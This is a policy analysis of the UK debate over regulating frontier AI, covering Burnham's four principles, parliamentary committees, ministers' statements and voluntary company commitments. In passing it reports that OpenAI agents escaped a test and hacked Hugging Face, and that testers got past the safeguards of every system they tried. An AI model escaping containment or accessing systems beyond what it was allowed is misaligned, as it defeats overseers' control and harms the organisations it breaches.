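At the start of the session, Burnham discussed a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions three days earlier, which he said the attackers had carried out with AI tools. He then read from the institute's letter to him. Its directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, and they had evidence that companies were speeding up their work by using AI to build their next models. Burnham told the chairs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security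 Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. He warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, 2026, *Burnham*).

He proposed four principles:

- people must be able to control AI at every level, tell when it is going wrong and intervene;
- developers must be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts, possibly working inside the laboratories, must be able to check how developers manage those risks;
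- governments and developers should pursue AI's benefits while keeping powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

The second and third principles address issues Onwurah raised in September, when she asked about incident reports and whether companies' safety tests were robust enough. Byrne pointed out at the session that they also resemble his committee's recommendations, and asked whether the companies would accept them. Burnham replied that he had spoken directly to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people there had told him intervention was needed, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

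None of the four principles commits the government to passing a UK law. Burnham offered them as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails" and planned to pursue them through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, also presented the statement as an appeal for countries to act together. That evening Downing Street also published the prime minister's letter to the chairs, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). An international agreement could reach American and Chinese developers more effectively than a British Act, but Britain would still need domestic law to make any of the principles binding on companies in the UK.

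## Voluntary commitments or statutory regulation

Onwurah made her fullest public argument about regulating AI in little more than a hundred words on 10 December 2025, in the debate where she also told MPs that Kendall had not committed to an AI bill. According to the Hansard text on Parallel Parliament, she accepted that UK law applies to AI "just as it applies online" and said the question was whether AI also needed its own regulation. She then compared AI with the internet.

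### The comparison with the internet

Onwurah said Britain had "refrained from regulating the internet" to support innovation, and that successive Conservative governments had not wanted to intervene in the market. Large companies had since largely taken over the internet, she said, and it lacked the diversity, creativity and safety that people might want. The natural conclusion, which she didn't state, is that Britain would repeat the mistake by leaving AI unregulated for the same reason. This assumes that the lack of regulation caused the internet's problems and that AI is similar enough to develop the same way, neither of which she claimed.

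Parliament gave Ofcom wide powers over broadcasting and telecoms in 2003 but no general power over websites, and it didn't pass the Online Safety Act until 2023. Labour was in office until May 2010, when Google and Facebook already had hundreds of millions of users, so Conservative reluctance explains only the later part of the delay.

It is harder to show that this restraint let large companies take over. A social network becomes more useful as more people join it, and a search engine improves as more people use it, so both markets tend to produce a few winners whatever the rules. Most of the winners also grew up in the United States, where British law did not apply. China controlled its internet tightly and still ended up with giants such as Tencent and Alibaba. Stronger competition law might have helped by blocking mergers such as Facebook's purchase of Instagram, which the UK's competition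 authority cleared in 2012, but a law on testing frontier models would not address mergers.

Her comparison works better on safety. Before the Online Safety Act, platforms were generally liable for illegal material only once they knew about it, so they had little reason to look for it.

Regulation can also make concentration worse, because a large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a start-up and can spend more on influencing the rules. The House of Lords committee report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) observed that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them. It told the government to guard against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. But according to SCL's summary, peers also warned that a few firms could rapidly consolidate control unless the government put competition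 and transparency first.

Labour's promise avoided part of this problem by covering only the few companies that build the most powerful models. Voluntary commitments don't rule out capture either, since an institute that needs companies' permission to test their models has a reason not to offend them. The high cost of training has restricted frontier AI to a few companies almost from the start. A British law is unlikely to make that market diverse, but there would at least be few companies to supervise.

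### What her committee recommended on generative AI

By the time of that debate, Onwurah's committee had called for binding rules on some AI services. Its July 2025 report on misinformation came from the inquiry she had announced to Kyle the previous November. The report recommended legislation to give generative AI platforms duties like those on other high-risk online services, and labels on AI-generated content.

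Onwurah defended the report in the Commons on 17 July. In extracts collected in Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Onwurah*, she agreed that AI content must carry labels and said companies had to act now because the risks would only increase. She said "we should not have to force the online companies to take action", since they could see the evidence for themselves. She evidently didn't think they had acted voluntarily.

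The government replied that the Online Safety Act already covered many generative AI services, and it did not accept the case for a new law. Months later, in February 2026, it conceded part of the point when Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that some chatbots fell outside the Act because they neither connected users with each other nor searched the live web. Ministers were seeking powers to bring these under the Act, and by May the Crime and Policing Act 2026 had granted them.

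### Questioning Narayan in February 2026

Onwurah, who is not a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, took part in that session as a guest. The transcript is the committee's *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). After Narayan compared AI to general-purpose statistical methods, Onwurah agreed that it might not be radically new as a technology, "but its impacts are new".

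Onwurah's main question was whether anyone had completed the regulatory gap analysis, a review of where existing rules fail to cover AI, that the previous science committee had requested in 2023. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" at the gaps across AI. His department had instead looked for gaps harm by harm, and he gave chatbots as an example. When Onwurah pressed him, he agreed that he could be confident only about DSIT's own areas. He didn't know whether regulators elsewhere had reviewed theirs, and he offered to write to her. The admission was awkward because the government's approach relies on each regulator to cover its own field.

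She then raised a December 2025 report in which the institute's testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried. She asked whether the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, and why it had changed the institute's name. Narayan explained the name change much as Kyle had to her a year earlier. On the statutory question, he said that he had seen no reason to reform the institute's design, though he would keep this under review, and that its access to unreleased models was unparalleled. Seven months later, the White House asked companies to hold models back from the institute.

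### The letter of September 2026

Onwurah wrote to Narayan on 4 September, after OpenAI agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. Her letter, on House of Commons notepaper, put four questions about AI safety:

- What did the incident mean for the UK's AI safety framework?
- What requirements existed to report such incidents, and did he think they were adequate?
- What had ministers discussed with developers about stopping AI systems from bypassing controls, and how confident were they in the companies' tests before release?
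- Did voluntary commitments "remain sufficient", or was the government considering further statutory requirements?

She did not answer the last question herself. Her wording implies that the commitments had been sufficient until then, though she may just have been polite. She also objected to Matt Clifford's dual role at ARIA and Anthropic.

Onwurah wanted a reply by 18 September and told Narayan that she intended to publish it. On that date, McDonald left Onwurah's safety questions for Narayan to answer. Neither Narayan nor the committee appears to have published an answer by early December.

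In his written statement of 7 September, Narayan told MPs that all the summer's incidents had happened in testing or development, in some cases after staff had deliberately reduced the safeguards. He said existing security practice and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He would consider whether official cyber security guidance, including a forthcoming statutory code of practice, should cover autonomous systems more fully. He also cited £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to help government respond to incidents involving agents. This partly answers her first question. He came closest to answering the fourth later that month, when he told Byrne that he was keeping every kind of intervention under consideration.

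Five days after her letter, Onwurah introduced her own bill on digital replicas of people. It would require companies to get a person's explicit consent before building a model of their behaviour, personality or preferences (Howse, 2026, *Tech giants need ban on creating AI-powered 'digital twins,' UK lawmaker says*). Howse thought the bill was unlikely to become law without the government's support. It would move away from regulation at the point of use by placing a duty on companies when they build such a model, before anyone has used it to cause harm.

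### The government's case

Ministers argue that AI's risks depend mostly on what people do with it. The same model can draft a letter, screen job applicants or help diagnose a patient, and Britain already has regulators for employment, data and medicine. In a Lords reply on 4 June, the government called AI a general-purpose technology and said most systems should therefore be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In January it had written to 19 regulators asking each to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI.

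Narayan told the human rights committee that a company's legal responsibilities are the same whether it uses AI or an older statistical method. A law written around the technology would also quickly become outdated, and Kendall's complaint that the Online Safety Act took eight years supports him on this.

The institute is meant to examine models before release, which regulators can't do, while regulators enforce the law afterwards. Narayan called this combination "an appropriate starting position". In May he told MPs that the institute was one of the only laboratories in the world to have worked with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic on its Mythos model, according to Westminster Brief. A regulator might struggle to match that, because companies tend to tell an adviser things they would keep from a body that could fine them. *Kanishka Narayan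 says countries must harden their defences against AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September he was also saying that testing was not enough and that countries had to build up their defences.

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, argued against a new law on 6 December, telling the BBC that Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". He opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty, and said that no single country could pass such a law on its own. In his view, having rules but nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, adds that officials feared the institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

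That access is worth protecting. The institute had recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, and a government would want to know about such abilities before a model is released to the public.

### Whether existing law reaches development

Regulation at the point of use cannot easily prevent harm that happens before anyone uses the product. At the February session Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system if they found serious risks in its design. He named only the conditions that data law places on automated decisions, and said most other regulators check compliance after release. Chakrabarti pointed out that medicines need approval first. Narayan replied that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". Onwurah had used the same comparison two months earlier to question the wisdom of holding back.

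He gave one example of a law aimed at developers, who can be held criminally liable for a model's ability to create child sexual abuse material. So ministers will regulate how companies build models when the harm is specific and serious enough.

The summer's incidents are harder for the government to explain. They began during testing and development, and Narayan told MPs that the organisations affected had all met the cyber security standards that applied to them. Tighter rules for those organisations might not have protected them, because the failure was in how the operators had contained their agents. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes hacking a crime, but the basic offence requires someone to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, which is hard to prove when an agent does something its operators did not expect. Narayan's point that good practice would have prevented the incidents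 also supports the case for statutory regulation, because some of the world's leading developers, and the institute itself, had not followed it when it was optional.

Two parliamentary committees, neither of which includes Onwurah, have since concluded that existing law is inadequate. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, called the law "patchy and confused". It found that developers could too easily pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and recommended an AI bill and a new regulator. It focused on rights such as privacy and equality, so its evidence is less directly relevant to agents escaping from tests.

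*Guardrails for growth*, the November report by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, deals with frontier AI itself. It identifies ten gaps, including weak controls on how companies train models and use them internally, no duty to produce safety evidence before release, and no mandatory incident reporting. The finding on incident reporting answers one of the questions Onwurah put to Narayan in September. The critics have much the stronger argument in this dispute.

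### Whether companies cooperate when it costs them

Voluntary access has been patchy since the institute's early days. In 2024, before Onwurah became chair, the committee reported that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, members considered any refusal a breach of what companies had agreed at Bletchley and wanted the next government to name any company that had refused.

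Access then improved enough for Narayan to boast about it, until it was interrupted in September 2026. The companies were responding to a request from their own government, so the interruption is weaker evidence of bad faith than it first appears. A British statute would have left them facing conflicting demands from the British and American governments, and they might have responded by releasing the models later in Britain. But a voluntary commitment is of limited use for national security if companies set it aside when a more powerful government asks.

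Companies have also acted against their commercial interests without a law requiring it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their own incidents over the summer, and Anthropic gave up revenue by pausing the release of its next frontier model. When David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked the Foreign Office about the pause at the end of November, the minister replied that the institute still had strong relationships with developers and was continuing to test the most capable models before deployment (Reed and Elmore, 2026, *USA*).

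But a company that chooses to pause can also choose to resume, and its rivals don't have to pause at all. When Byrne's committee invited four developers to appear in September, its proposed questions included what would stop competition from producing a race to the bottom (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026). *Guardrails for growth* concluded that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe. Such disagreements test the present system most because the institute can publish its findings or warn ministers but cannot stop a release.

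Companies have meanwhile kept making promises. In October the White House and leading developers released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a free-market American think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the commitment as a path to self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. In December several developers signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes the principles as commitments to a "human-centred approach". Voluntary pledges are quick to agree and can lead companies towards common standards, but another set does little to reassure anyone who doubts that companies will keep the earlier ones.

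### Whether Britain can act alone

Reynolds is right that Parliament can't control how an American or Chinese company trains a model at home. *Guardrails for growth* also acknowledges that foreign firms develop most of the leading models outside UK jurisdiction. It expresses particular concern about Chinese open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control once they are public.

But Parliament can decide what a company must do before selling a model in Britain, as Byrne replied to Reynolds. Britain already regulates foreign technology companies this way through the Online Safety Act, and the largest American platforms have stayed. Reynolds's objection therefore depends on whether the British market is worth more to AI developers than the cost and precedent of obeying a British law.

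The Centre for the Governance of AI's figures on delayed and withheld releases give a rough idea of how a UK law might affect access to AI models. The EU, which has an AI law, did only a little worse than the UK, and other European rules may account for some of the gap. But the EU is a much bigger market, so a company might be more willing to give up Britain. The figures make a complete loss of access look unlikely, but more delays would harm British users, including the people defending British networks.

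The institute's early access is more fragile than the public's, because companies can sell a model in Britain without showing it to the institute first. A badly designed law might make the institute's cooperative relationship with companies legalistic, as officials fear. Parliament could reduce that risk by making early testing a condition of sale while keeping the institute separate from whichever regulator enforced it. The government has already moved some way towards compulsion with the cyber security clause that would let it test foreign companies' models.

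Of the risks from AI agents, Narayan told MPs in September that "no country can address them alone". That is a good reason to seek an international agreement, but a weak reason to wait for one before acting at home. Byrne's committee proposed both domestic and international measures: targeted legislation, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It warned that each would have limits on its own. Its report dealt mainly with what the government should do at home, but alongside it the committee invited evidence on how Britain could use its 2027 G20 presidency to secure the convention.
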